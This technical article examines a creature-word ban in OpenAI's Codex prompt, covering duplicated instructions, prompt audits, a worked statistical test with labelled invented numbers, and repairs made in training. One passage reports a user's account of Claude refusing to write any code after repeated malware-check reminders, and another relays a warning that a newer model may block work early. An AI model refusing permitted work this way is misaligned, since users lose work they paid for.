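A developer can also explain why the rule exists. The Anthropic guide contrasts "NEVER use ellipses" with a version that adds a reason: the answer will be read aloud by software that can't pronounce them. The improved version still contains "never", so Anthropic's objection is to the missing reason. Given the reason, a model can infer that other unpronounceable symbols might cause the same problem, and that an ellipsis is harmless in a file that won't be read aloud.

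The same approach could help with a ban on creatures. The sentence "Readers find creature metaphors distracting in technical explanations" gives the model a way to handle all four tasks in the first table, because the name of a query language is not a distraction. This benefit is plausible given Anthropic's advice, but the guide offers no figures for it.

Emphatic wording makes a ban more likely to reach too far. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models. If a developer wrote "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" because an older model neglected the tool, a newer model might use it too often. Anthropic recommends writing "Use this tool when..." in a normal tone. The goblin line's "absolutely and unambiguously" is the same kind of emphasis, so a developer who copies the line for a model that follows instructions more closely may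 get a stricter ban than OpenAI had with GPT-5.5.

OpenAI similarly advises developers moving to GPT-5.5 not to carry over every instruction from an older prompt, because this can make answers overly mechanical. In its guide to GPT-6, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than its predecessors but can also be more sensitive to instructions in other files it reads. A careless ban in a forgotten project file may therefore noticeably affect Astra even if it had little effect on an older model.

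### A narrower goblin line

A developer could combine these approaches in a rule like this one:

"Do not make up animal or creature metaphors or nicknames for code, bugs or people. Use established terms, such as zombie process, and existing names, such as goblin.png, as usual."

The words "make up" limit the ban to creature metaphors that Codex invents. A rule against all creature metaphors would also forbid "bug", "daemon" and "canary release", which programmers now use as ordinary terms. "Troll" is also an ordinary term, so a moderator would keep it. Codex can still mention the Raccoon attack when the user asks only about attacks in general, because the name already exists. The ban also forbids names that Codex invents in code, such as CacheGremlin.

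The rule is a little longer than OpenAI's and less certain to stop the habit. A model with a strong enough habit could treat "little perf gremlin" as an established term, since programmers have long blamed gremlins for unexplained faults. If that happened often, the developer could name "gremlin" as an example of a forbidden nickname and accept a small risk that the model would avoid naming the Gremlin query language. The model might also apply the rule when a user asks for a funny explanation with a goblin in it, so the developer of a product with many such users should add "unless the user asks for them".

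None of the evidence above compares this wording with OpenAI's on the same requests. The narrower version should cause fewer mistakes with legitimate names but could allow more unwanted mentions of goblins, and a developer would have to measure both effects before choosing it.

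## Finding and judging duplicated instructions

Replacing OpenAI's goblin line with a narrower one would require changing it in more than one place. Press reports counted two copies in the Codex prompt, while a Japanese report counted four in the file where OpenAI stores the prompt. Both counts can be right, because the file contains two forms of the prompt and each includes the line twice.

### Two copies in the prompt, four in the file

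OpenAI keeps the Codex prompts in models.json, a file with an entry for each model. docs.rs' *lha 1.0.2* contains a copy from another developer's package, in which the assistant is called LHA instead of Codex. That developer clearly changed some of the text, but both goblin lines and the rules just before them match the ones Gizmodo quoted from OpenAI's file.

The entry for GPT-5.5 has the prompt under two labels. The `base_instructions` text is complete and includes a playful personality. The `instructions_template` text is nearly identical but has a placeholder where Codex can insert a different personality. *Commit graph*, a mirror of the Codex project's change log, mentions "more robust fallback behavior" when there is no template. This suggests that Codex sends one version or the other, so the model receives two copies of the goblin line.

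The copies have the same positions in both forms:

| Section of the prompt | Position of the goblin line | Rule just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer instructions | Last of nine rules | Match the tone of the answer to the personality |
| Intermediary updates | Fifth of twelve rules | Don't praise a plan by contrasting it with a worse one |

Fewer than 100 words separate the two copies, and both are in the last tenth of the prompt.

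Copies of the goblin instruction are easy to miscount because each form of the prompt is a single, very long line in the file. A search tool that counts matching lines finds two in this entry, while one that counts every match finds four. The line count equals the number of copies the model receives only by coincidence, since it would still be two if each form contained the instruction ten times.

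Nobody at OpenAI has publicly explained the repetition. One copy is in the section on the short updates Codex writes while it works, and the other is in the section on its final answer. OpenAI may have wanted the rule in both sections, or someone may have pasted it into the second without checking the first. Gizmodo took the repetition as a sign that the point was important to the developers, but OpenAI had not replied to its request for comment. Nick Pash, who works on Codex, wrote that the goblin business "really isn't a marketing gimmick", but that doesn't explain the second copy.

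### How duplicates arise

Prompts with separate sections for different kinds of output are prone to duplication. The person who edits the rules for updates may not read the rules for final answers, or may not trust the model to apply a rule from one section to the other. Codex's prompt has the goblin line in both sections, and each section also has its own instruction to match the tone to the personality.

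A duplicated instruction can go unnoticed when one copy is in an interchangeable personality. Suppose a developer adds "no creature jokes" to Codex's friendly personality because the jokes seem to come from there. If the rest of the prompt already contains the ban twice, users with that personality now have a prompt with three copies, and a developer who tests only the default settings would not see the third.

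Users can add more copies. According to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, Codex inserts a user's developer instructions before the contents of AGENTS.md, a file of instructions kept with a project. If a team bans goblins in both places, the model receives four copies of the rule, two from OpenAI and two from the team. A user who replaces the base instructions removes only OpenAI's two copies.

Instruction files tend to grow. In *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, a guide for users of OpenAI's coding agents, Provencher writes that people who have used agents for a year have probably accumulated "a lot of bloated instructions". Many of these corrected a fault in an earlier model. He recommends going through AGENTS.md and asking whether the task still needs each instruction.

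Software can also insert the same reminder repeatedly during a session. A user quoted in *Regression*, a Hacker News discussion, describes this happening in Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents. Every time the agent read a file, the system attached an instruction to check it for malware. Claude used time and tokens on the check, decided that the file was harmless, and then took the reminder to mean that it could not write any code. The user's company still paid for those sessions.

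This is one user's account, and the reminder's wording may be at fault, since a single ambiguous copy could cause the same refusal. But repetition gives the model more chances to misread it. If Claude had an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading the reminder at each file read, a session with 30 reads would have about a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^30) of at least one refusal.

Even a reminder that the model understands perfectly uses tokens. In the thread *"Tool Specificity" spam bug*, users of Google's programming tool Antigravity complain that the same boilerplate appears with every tool call and uses up their credits. Someone replied that an attempt to reproduce the problem failed.

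However, Gamage found that repeating rules during a long conversation restored compliance, so a developer shouldn't remove every reminder on principle. A reminder late in a session puts the rule close to the next answer, which a second copy at the start can't do.

### Whether a second copy strengthens a rule

Lavrenko (2026) tests duplication most directly, in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*. Seven open models answered 300 medical multiple-choice questions with an instruction to work through eight headings in order, from the facts to a final answer, and to compare their first choice with an alternative along the way. Lavrenko put this instruction in the system message, before the question, after the question, or in some combination of these, and used software to check each answer for all eight parts.

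| Position of the instruction | Copies | Answers that passed all eight checks |
|---|---|---|
| System message | 1 | 88.8% |
| Before the question | 1 | 92.6% |
| After the question | 1 | 89.3% |
| System message and before | 2 | 91.5% |
| System message and after | 2 | 94.5% |
| Before and after | 2 | 93.5% |
| All three | 3 | 93.2% |

On average, a second copy of the instruction raised the pass rate from 90.2 to 93.2 per cent, and a third added nothing. The improvement was hard to see. Lavrenko took 30 pairs of answers in which the software had passed only the one written with two copies. A judge who did not know which answer was which saw no difference in 20 pairs and preferred the two-copy answer in 10, short of the 28 Lavrenko had required to confirm the software's verdicts. The share of correct medical answers was 60.2 per cent with either one copy or two.

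The average also obscures the result most relevant to Codex, whose prompt puts both goblin lines before the user's request. The closest arrangement in the table has one copy in the system message and one before the question. It scored 91.5 per cent, slightly less than a single copy before the question. Most of the benefit came from adding a copy after the question, where the goblin prompt has none.

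The one prohibition in Lavrenko's instruction was that the model must not choose an answer before the section reserved for it. Models broke this rule in 1.5 per cent of answers with one copy of the instruction, 2.3 per cent with two and 3.1 per cent with three, so the prohibition worked less well when repeated. The effect is small, and it may have occurred because models with two copies wrote 7.5 per cent more before answering and had more room to choose an answer early. It is still a reason not to assume that repeating a ban makes it more effective.

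People sometimes cite Google research in favour of repetition. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent seven commercial models the same prompt twice in a row. When the models did not reason step by step, this clearly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and clearly reduced it in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the extra length did not explain the improvement.

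Their explanation is that a model processes text from left to right, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If the answer options come before the question, the model has to process them before it has seen the question. When the prompt is repeated, the model can use the question from the first copy as it processes the options in the second. In one artificial task, finding the 25th name in a list of 50, repeating the prompt raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21 to 97 per cent.

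The second goblin line gets no such benefit, because the model reads both copies before it reaches the user's request. Leviathan and colleagues also found that repetition helped much less when they asked models to reason step by step. It produced 5 clear gains and 1 loss, and 22 tests showed no clear difference. Codex runs GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning by default, so this is the more relevant result.

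Repeating only part of the prompt has produced mixed results. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that repeating the question neither improved nor reduced performance on three sets of reading and factual questions. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2024), models had to judge whether a social media post's author was depressed, answering only yes or no. One version of the prompt ended with a second line that reworded the format rule. With this line added, accuracy rose by more than 10 per cent in several models based on Mistral and by around 1 or 2 per cent in most others, but fell in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-3.5-Turbo. These are old models, but the spread suggests that a developer can't rely on a result from a different model.

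In ReboundBench, the set of prompts that Mann and colleagues used to test forbidden words, the "Repetition" condition placed a type of distracting text after the ban. Its results therefore do not show what a second copy of the ban would do.

### Priming, length and emphasis

A second copy could do harm by naming the forbidden words again. Rana found that a ban sometimes made a word more likely. Two copies of the goblin line put twelve creature names into the prompt instead of six. Rana used only one instruction in each prompt, so we don't know whether a second mention adds to the effect of the first.

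Length is a less convincing worry for a rule this short. Many studies have found that models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes the best-known of these tests, IFScale, in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a text that included between 10 and 500 given words. The strongest models did well up to a certain number of words and then got sharply worse. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), nearly all models did worse once a prompt contained more than 15 constraints, and *AGENTIF* (2025) reports a similar decline with longer instructions for agents.

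However, each additional instruction in IFScale added a new requirement, whereas an exact copy of the goblin line adds none. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o obeyed a rule about forbidden keywords 95 per cent of the time when it was the only rule. If a prompt had ten different rules, each obeyed independently at that rate, the model would obey all ten in 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, of its answers. An exact duplicate of one of them does not count as an eleventh rule, because any answer that breaks one copy also breaks the other. The second copy of the goblin line adds 25 words to a prompt of over 3,500, and it would take many such duplicates to make a noticeable difference.

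The most plausible danger is that the model treats repetition as emphasis. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested emphasis, though not repetition, by giving models a rule in the system prompt and then a user request that conflicted with it. Average compliance was 78.3 per cent with a simple rule, 93.2 per cent with a stricter version that rejected attempts to override it, and 85.0 per cent with the strictest version. Between the two stricter versions, DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6 to 41.1 per cent, while Qwen 3 235B rose from 70.6 to 82.0. Stronger wording can therefore improve compliance in one model and sharply reduce it in another. Emphasising a style ban also risks making the model apply it too broadly.

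The one good reason to put a rule in two places is to make a prompt work with several models. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* reports that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of a list more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models did better with later ones, so a developer could reasonably put an important rule at both ends. The goblin lines are too close together to provide this benefit.

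These tests suggest that the second goblin line makes little difference to how often GPT-5.5 mentions creatures, but this is an educated guess because none of them repeated a ban on particular words. The stronger argument against duplicates is what happens when someone edits them.

### When one copy changes

Suppose a developer replaces the first goblin line with the narrower rule from the previous section, which allows existing names, but leaves the second line unchanged. In the example of the game that crashes without goblin.png, Codex can now name the file in its final answer, but if it follows the old rule strictly, it would still call it "an image file" in the updates. The user may spend ten minutes looking for the wrong image before the final answer arrives.

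That is the simple case, in which the model applies each rule only to its own section. GPT-5.5 might instead follow the stricter rule everywhere, and the developer would conclude that the new wording had failed. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that tension and conflict between instructions are an important reason why models follow long lists of them less well. A copied instruction can conflict with the original once somebody has partly updated it and the two no longer match.

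Newer models may react more visibly to conflicting instructions. In its guide to GPT-6, OpenAI warns that unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill file, which holds instructions for one kind of task, may cause GPT-6 Astra to pause and block work early. Conflicting instructions about goblins are unlikely to stop a programming task, but conflicting rules about deleting files could. OpenAI advises developers to state which instructions take priority.

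A forgotten copy can also make a test misleading. A developer who deletes one goblin line and sees no change in the number of goblins might conclude that the ban never worked, but the number may be unchanged because the other line is still there. This mistake is easier to make because the prompt is stored in two forms, and someone could remove both lines from `base_instructions` while Codex continues to use the template.

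Duplicates in different words are harder to keep consistent. One section of Codex's prompt includes five instructions not to revert changes the model did not make. The first makes an exception for explicit requests, but the last, which ends with "you do NOT revert them", does not. If a user asks Codex to undo a colleague's edits, the first instruction, read literally, permits it and the last forbids it. GPT-5.5 can probably work out what OpenAI meant, but anyone who wants to change the exception has to check five sentences.

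### An audit of the final text

A developer can find most of these problems in an afternoon, provided the search covers the text that the model actually receives.

1. Print the assembled prompt. The file in the repository may differ from it. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Model Catalogue Architecture*, explains that Codex can take its information about models from a list bundled with the program, a remote list or a local file, and that the local file overrides the others. The developer should capture a complete request for each personality, with the usual project files loaded. At least one capture should come from late in a long session, because reminders attached to file reads won't appear in the first request.

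2. Count the exact copies. The search should count every match, not every matching line, and ignore capital letters. For each copy, the developer notes the section, the neighbouring rules and the file it came from.

3. Look for the same rule in other words. Searching for "goblin" in Codex's prompt misses a rule in the final answer section against "coined metaphors", which would also forbid calling a slow function a perf gremlin. The section on updates has no such rule, so final answers have more protection than updates. Someone should also read the whole prompt for text that encourages the habit. Codex's personality is "playful", and another section warns the model about answering "an older ghost still lingering in the thread", which is exactly the kind of metaphor that the goblin line is there to prevent.

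4. Ask the model for help, but check its answers. Provencher suggests having GPT-6 Astra audit a project's instructions. OpenAI's guide includes a prompt that tells the model, when a skill makes it pause or change direction, to name the file and quote the instruction responsible. A model can misquote its instructions, so the developer should look for each quotation in the printed text.

5. Give each rule one owner. One person maintains the wording in one place, and if the rule has to appear in two sections, software copies it from there. Some duplicates outside the prompt are worth keeping. Provencher points out that other people who work on a project may use different models, and a rule in the project's files may be the only copy that reaches them.

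6. Compare the versions. With two copies there are four to test: neither, only the first, only the second, and both. The developer should count creatures in updates and final answers separately, since each copy may affect mainly its own section, and include some requests that need a creature's name. If one copy does as well as two in both kinds of message, the other can go.

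## A worked test of a ban

Counting mentions of creatures with and without each copy of a ban can show whether that copy is redundant, but not whether readers are better off, because the assistant may replace its goblins with other jokes or leave out names that users need. Checking all of this takes more versions of the prompt and more kinds of task.

Suppose the company whose coding assistant keeps calling bugs gremlins has written a ban on six creatures. It tests five versions of its developer prompt, which differ only in these additions:

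| Version | Text added to the prompt |
|---|---|
| No ban | None |
| One copy | "Do not mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless the task requires it." |
| Two copies | The same sentence in two sections |
| Unrelated ban | "Do not mention violins, trumpets, clarinets, banjos, tubas or cymbals unless the task requires it." |
| Style instruction | "Explain faults in plain technical terms and call each component by its name." |

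### What each comparison isolates

The difference between one copy of the ban and none is the total effect of adding it, which is what users will notice. Part of that effect may come from adding any prohibition at all. In experiments by Ramnauth and Scassellati, for example, even an unrelated ban moved answers slightly closer in meaning, on average, to the concept the researchers were tracking.

The unrelated ban measures how much of the drop in goblins would come from adding any similar ban. It has the same form as the creature ban, and the team adjusts its list until both bans have the same number of tokens. If goblins also become rarer when the prompt forbids violins, less of the drop is due to naming creatures. The list should leave out words the assistant needs for its work, since a ban on furniture would stop a programmer's assistant from mentioning data tables.

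*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) used a similar control to study instructions that make coding agents reason for longer. Control prompts as long as the real instructions produced 0.96 to 1.05 times the usual amount of reasoning, so the extra length did not explain the increases. The exact wording did matter, since one instruction multiplied reasoning by 3.0 in its concise form and by 6.7 in a verbose one. A result for one wording of a creature ban may therefore not hold for another.

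Comparing two copies of the ban with one shows whether the second copy has any effect where the team put it. The comparison can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of position, but the team only has to decide whether to delete the second copy.

The style instruction names no creature, so it can't prime the model with one. Comparing it with the ban shows whether the team needs a list of forbidden words. The two instructions differ in several ways, so if the style instruction works better, the team can use it but won't know exactly why it worked better.

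### Keeping everything else the same

OpenAI's command for running Codex without the goblin lines provides a version with no ban. It copies the base instructions for GPT-5.5 into a new file, deletes every line containing "goblins", and starts Codex with that file. Comparing the result with an ordinary session could be misleading, because Codex may build its usual prompt from the template, with a different personality. It is safer to make all five files from the same base instructions and load them the same way.

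The team also records the model's exact identifier and the time of each request, because a provider can change the model behind a name. According to Wu and colleagues, Xiaomi did this on 25 September 2026, three days after launching MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The server can also affect results. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured how the behaviour of small models changes after further training, and found that readings for one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. The team should therefore send each task to all five versions at about the same time, in random order. If it ran one version on Monday and the next on Tuesday, it could mistake a change in the service for an effect of the prompt.

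The reasoning setting can hide an effect almost entirely. One of Kaplan's models was trained on medical advice, three-quarters of which was harmful. On one set of questions, it gave acceptable answers 30 points less often than a version trained only on correct advice when reasoning was off, but only about 1 point less often when reasoning was on. A style ban differs from harmful training data, but the team should still test it with the reasoning setting its customers use.

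The test should also leave the temperature unchanged. This setting controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it just to get steadier results. A low temperature could be very misleading when the habit is rare. If "gremlin" has a 10 per cent chance at some point in a sentence and another token is more likely, software that always picks the most likely token will never produce "gremlin" there.

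Every version receives the same 2,000 tasks: 1,600 single requests and 400 conversations of 20 turns. The test includes long conversations because a ban may weaken as a session goes on. The team counts only the last answer in each conversation. It writes the user's messages in advance, using ones that make sense whatever the assistant has said, such as "Now add a test for this." Each version writes all its own earlier answers, because a recorded history would give every version the same mentions of goblins to imitate and hide part of the ban's effect.

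Finally, the team runs the version with no ban twice. Kaplan calls this a null test, because the true difference between the two runs is zero. In one set of 40 such tests, 2 showed an apparent difference, which is the number expected by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. If the company's two runs differ by much more than would be expected by chance, something is wrong with the test.

### Labelling substitutes blind

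Software can count the listed words if the team sets up the search carefully. Rana counted a forbidden word only when no letter or digit was next to it, which suited one-word answers. In a coding assistant's answers, the same rule would miss "goblins" and "CacheGremlin".

Substitutes are harder to count because they can take almost any form, such as a cache with a snacking problem. Somebody has to read the answers, and a reader who knows which ones came from the prompt with the ban may look harder for substitutes there. The following procedure reduces that risk:

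1. A colleague who won't label any answers mixes the five versions together, gives each answer a random number and keeps the key.

2. The readers see only the user's messages and the answer. They don't see the developer prompt, the date or the original filename.

3. For every answer, they decide whether it contains a made-up creature, character or playful image that the explanation doesn't need. They don't decide whether the image is a substitute, because they would have to guess what the model would otherwise have written. After they finish, software divides the answers they marked into those with a listed word and those without.

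4. Two people label each answer independently, and a third settles disagreements. They work from a written rule with examples of acceptable images as well as unnecessary ones. Wu and colleagues recommend finding patterns in one sample and testing them in another, so the team writes the rule from trial answers that don't count towards the results.

5. The colleague slips in a few answers whose correct label is already clear, to check that the readers apply the rule. Lavrenko added six check pairs to a blind comparison of 30 pairs.

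The readers can still sometimes guess which answers were written under the ban. An answer that says "I'm not allowed to mention goblins" makes this obvious, so the team counts such answers separately.

Five versions produce 10,000 answers. At half a minute each, one person would need about 83 hours to read them, so the team may want a language model to do the first pass. That model also needs to work blind. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current models to mark the writing in four documents and changed only the filename. Claude Sonnet 5.5's average mark for one document varied by up to 0.85 points out of 10. The direction of the effect depended on the document, so the team couldn't correct for it by subtracting a constant. The team can avoid this risk by not using filenames that identify the version, such as no_ban_0412.txt.

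The team also shouldn't tell a model that it is labelling its own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as someone else's, whoever had produced it. When the models weren't told whose work they were scoring, they no longer favoured their own.

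Researchers disagree about how much uncertainty a model labeller adds. In Kaplan's study, it accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability in a comparison. But Kaplan had the same model label the same replies twice, which doesn't measure how the labels would change with a different model or a differently worded instruction. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, included those choices and found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent too small, so corrected intervals would be two to three times as wide. The team should therefore relabel some of the answers using at least a second model and a second wording of the instruction.

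Kaplan argues that a labeller's mistakes largely cancel out when it makes the same ones before and after a change, unless the change is of a kind it misses. If the labelling model recognises goblins but misses the snacking cache, and the ban replaces one with the other, the habit will seem to have disappeared. To check for this, people should read a random sample of the answers in which the labelling model found nothing.

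### The invented results

All the numbers in this example are invented. The example compares the prompt without the ban to the prompt with one copy of the ban. No answer contains both a listed word and a substitute.

| Measure | No ban | One copy | Change in percentage points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a listed word | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 6 of 2,000 (0.3%) | −2.7 ± 0.8 |
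| Answers with a substitute | 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) | 76 of 2,000 (3.8%) | +1.8 ± 1.0 |
| Answers with either | 100 of 2,000 (5.0%) | 82 of 2,000 (4.1%) | −0.9 ± 1.3 |
| Correct use of a needed word | 196 of 200 (98%) | 178 of 200 (89%) | −9.0 ± 4.8 |

With the ban, the habit as a whole fell from 5.0 to 4.1 per cent of answers, a fall of less than a fifth. Listed words appear in 54 fewer answers, but substitutes appear in 36 more, offsetting two thirds of that drop. A developer who counted only the listed words would report that the ban removed 90 per cent of the habit.

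Even that small fall may be due to chance. Miller gives the standard formula for the 95 per cent interval around a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, each measured on n answers:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For the whole habit, this is

(0.041 − 0.050) ± 1.96 × √[(0.050 × 0.950)/2,000 + (0.041 × 0.959)/2,000] = −0.009 ± 0.013

The interval for the habit runs from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 0.4. It includes zero, so the team can't tell whether the ban reduced the habit. They also can't conclude that the ban had no effect, since a fall of 2.2 points would cut the habit almost in half. The interval for substitutes runs from a rise of 0.8 points to a rise of 2.8. It excludes zero, so the increase in substitutes is unlikely to be due to chance.

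The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, although both versions received the same tasks. Miller recommends using the difference on each task instead, which usually gives a narrower interval. The totals in the table aren't enough to calculate that interval, because its width depends on how many tasks produced the habit under both versions. If 40 did, the interval for the whole habit would be −0.9 ± 1.0 points, which still includes zero. If 60 did, it would be −0.9 ± 0.8, and the team could say the habit had fallen. A real team would have the individual answers and should use the per-task differences.

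If the paired interval still includes zero, the team needs more tasks. By the unpaired formula, it needs about 8,400 answers per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall from 5.0 to 4.1 per cent.

The number of versions also matters, because five versions make ten pairs and one pair may well differ by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends accounting for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons. A simple correction for ten comparisons replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.81. The rise in substitutes is then 1.8 ± 1.5 points, which still excludes zero.

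The team will probably learn little about the second copy from this test. With one copy, only 6 answers contain a listed word. If two copies brought that down to 3, the difference could easily be due to chance. To find out whether the second copy helps, the team would need many more answers or a separate set of requests that often lead the model to mention goblins.

### When the count is zero

Suppose the team tries another wording on 1,000 answers and finds no goblins. If the true rate were 0.3 per cent, the chance of finding none would be 0.997^1,000, or about 5 per cent. A rate that high is still just plausible, so it would be wrong to report a rate of zero.

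*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical researchers, gives the general rule that if none of n patients has a particular side effect, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate is 3/n. If none of 1,000 answers mentions goblins, the limit is 0.3 per cent, so an assistant that gives 100,000 answers a day could still mention them in up to 300. To bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent, the team would need 3,000 answers without a goblin.

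The rule also applies to the check on the model labeller. If people reread 300 of the answers in which the labeller found no image and they find none either, it could still be missing an image in 1 per cent of such answers. Each version has about 1,900 of these answers, so that would be about 19 missed images, more than half the rise in substitutes.

### Answers from the same conversation

Once an assistant has called a bug a goblin, the word is in the text it receives for its next answer, so it is more likely to use the word again. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models that use tools became much more likely to retry a failed command when it already appeared twice in the conversation. Telling them in the system prompt not to repeat failed commands made no clear difference. Repeating a command is different from repeating a metaphor, but the result is a good reason not to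 treat 20 answers from one conversation as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

Miller describes a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if every question were independent.

The same mistake could change the conclusion in the invented example. Suppose the 2,000 answers came from 200 conversations of ten answers each. If each conversation contributes m answers and any two of them have correlation ρ, the interval widens by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1.9. The rise in substitutes becomes 1.8 ± 2.0 points, and the team can no longer be confident that it is real.

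The company avoids this problem by counting one answer per conversation. If it also wants to know when the ban starts to weaken, it can count all 20 answers, but it should calculate the interval by resampling whole conversations. If none of 1,000 answers from 50 conversations contains a goblin, those answers could, in the worst case, give no more information than 50 independent answers, which would put the upper limit at 6 per cent.

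### What the ban costs

The 200 additional tasks all need a listed word, such as the name of the Gremlin query language. The assistant uses the word correctly in 196 tasks without the ban and in 178 with it, a loss of 9 percentage points. The confidence interval for the loss is about 4 to 14 points, so the damage is clear even in this small set, but a test of this size would often miss a loss of less than about 6 points.

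How much this matters depends on how often customers need the listed words. If 1 request in 200 needs one, 100,000 requests include 500 that do. The ban spoils about 45 of those answers and removes about 900 unnecessary images across all 100,000, assuming the uncertain 0.9-point fall is real. Some teams would accept this, though a missing name can do more harm than a silly metaphor. If the company sells mainly to people who use graph databases and 1 request in 10 needs a listed word, the ban spoils about 900 answers per 100,000 requests and is hard to justify.

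The team also checks ordinary tasks by giving each version programming problems with automatic tests and comparing how many the assistant solves. It records the length of the answers, because creatures are more likely to come up in longer ones. In a separate blind reading, people judge whether the explanations are correct and easy to follow.

This check needs many tasks. Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code caused a 3 per cent drop in one evaluation, so a loss of about that size is worth looking for. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,000 questions, and that calculation leaves out the randomness in a model's answers. If a team runs 100 problems and sees no change, it has ruled out only a large loss.

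### Choosing what to do

Before the test, the team should write down how large a fall in the habit would justify the ban and how large a loss it would accept. Otherwise, it will be tempted to choose limits that suit the results. If an interval is too wide to show whether the result meets these limits, the team should collect more answers before it decides.

In the invented example, the company should reword the ban because the assistant has replaced most of the banned words with other images and leaves out names that customers need. The new wording should describe the unwanted images and exempt existing names. The company should then run the test again.

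| Pattern of results | Action |
|---|---|
| The whole habit falls clearly, with no unacceptable loss in needed words or task quality | Keep the ban |
| Two copies do no better than one in a test large enough to show a difference | Keep one copy and remove the other |
| The habit falls, but the assistant leaves out words that users need | Reword the ban to protect those uses |
| Listed words fall, but substitutes replace most of them | Reword the ban to describe the unwanted style |
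| The style instruction works as well as the ban and does less damage | Reword by replacing the ban with the style instruction |
| Listed words fall no more than they do under the unrelated ban | Remove the ban |
| Task quality falls by more than the limit | Remove the ban |
| Every wording leaves too much of the habit or does too much damage | Retrain the model, or report the habit to its maker |

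## Removing the habit at its source and withdrawing the ban

The ban in Codex was a stopgap, because GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found out why its models kept mentioning goblins. To fix the habit in later models, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, and filtered training data that contained creature words.

### Three repairs and their gaps

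Retiring the Nerdy personality had the quickest effect, because it removed a prompt that asked for playful language. But it did not change the model's parameters, so a user who asks for the same tone in their own instructions may well bring the goblins back. Retiring the personality also did not help GPT-5.5, which never had it.

Without the reward, future reinforcement learning should no longer push models towards the word. But OpenAI's audit of its rewards covered only "goblin" and "gremlin", so it would probably have missed a reward that favoured ghosts or saboteurs. Answers from earlier models are still a risk when used as fine-tuning examples, and OpenAI warns that they can also spread a habit as preference data, which marks one answer to a request as better than another. If the better answer happens to contain a goblin, the next model may learn to favour goblins even though the original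 reward is gone.

The filter deals with those old answers, but it can remove too little or too much. A search for creature words misses a joke about a cache with a snacking problem, so the wider habit can stay in the data. The search also catches answers that need the words, such as fairy tales, moderation policies and queries written in Gremlin. OpenAI's report does not describe how the filter told good uses from bad ones, or whether it removed whole examples.

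A careless filter could remove useful programming data. "Troll" appears in "controller" and "ogre" in "progress", so searching for those letters anywhere in the text would remove answers about game controllers and progress bars. Matching whole words avoids this but still removes the Gremlin queries.

The loss can look small on average. If 5,000 of a million fine-tuning examples contain a creature word, and 1,500 of those need it, deleting all 5,000 would remove only 0.5 per cent of the data but could remove every example of a Gremlin query. The model would probably still know Gremlin from its general training text, but it would have had less practice in answering questions about it. A more careful developer could have someone judge each example in context and rewrite only the sentences where the creature word is unwanted.

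OpenAI published its report before it had results from a model trained with all three repairs, so the report can't show how well they worked together.

### When a habit spreads beyond its prompt

OpenAI rewarded mentions of goblins only under the Nerdy prompt, but they also became more common without it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread by training a goblin habit into two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

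They had Qwen answer ordinary requests under a prompt that called it a nerdy, playful mentor and told it to always include "Goblin", and kept only the answers that contained the word. They then trained separate copies of each model on these answers, each copy with a different system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or an instruction to be a journalist. Finally, they gave every copy new requests, both with the system prompt it was trained on and with the others.

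The habits varied in how far they spread beyond their training prompts. When Qwen learned the habit under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0 per cent of answers under that prompt and 39.4 per cent under other prompts. In an experiment with three other training prompts, the averages were 63.8 per cent under the training prompt and 0.4 per cent under other prompts.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the training prompt is to the model's default persona, which is how it behaves without special instructions. Training close to that default changes something the model uses under every prompt, but if the training prompt makes the model behave very differently, the change is more limited to that prompt.

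To test this, they took the model before any goblin training and averaged its hidden states over 10,000 web texts for each prompt. They then measured the distance between each average and the one with no system prompt. The trained behaviour tended to spread less when this distance was greater. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, averaged over goblins and three other behaviours. Distance therefore helps identify riskier prompts, but it can't predict how many goblins will appear.

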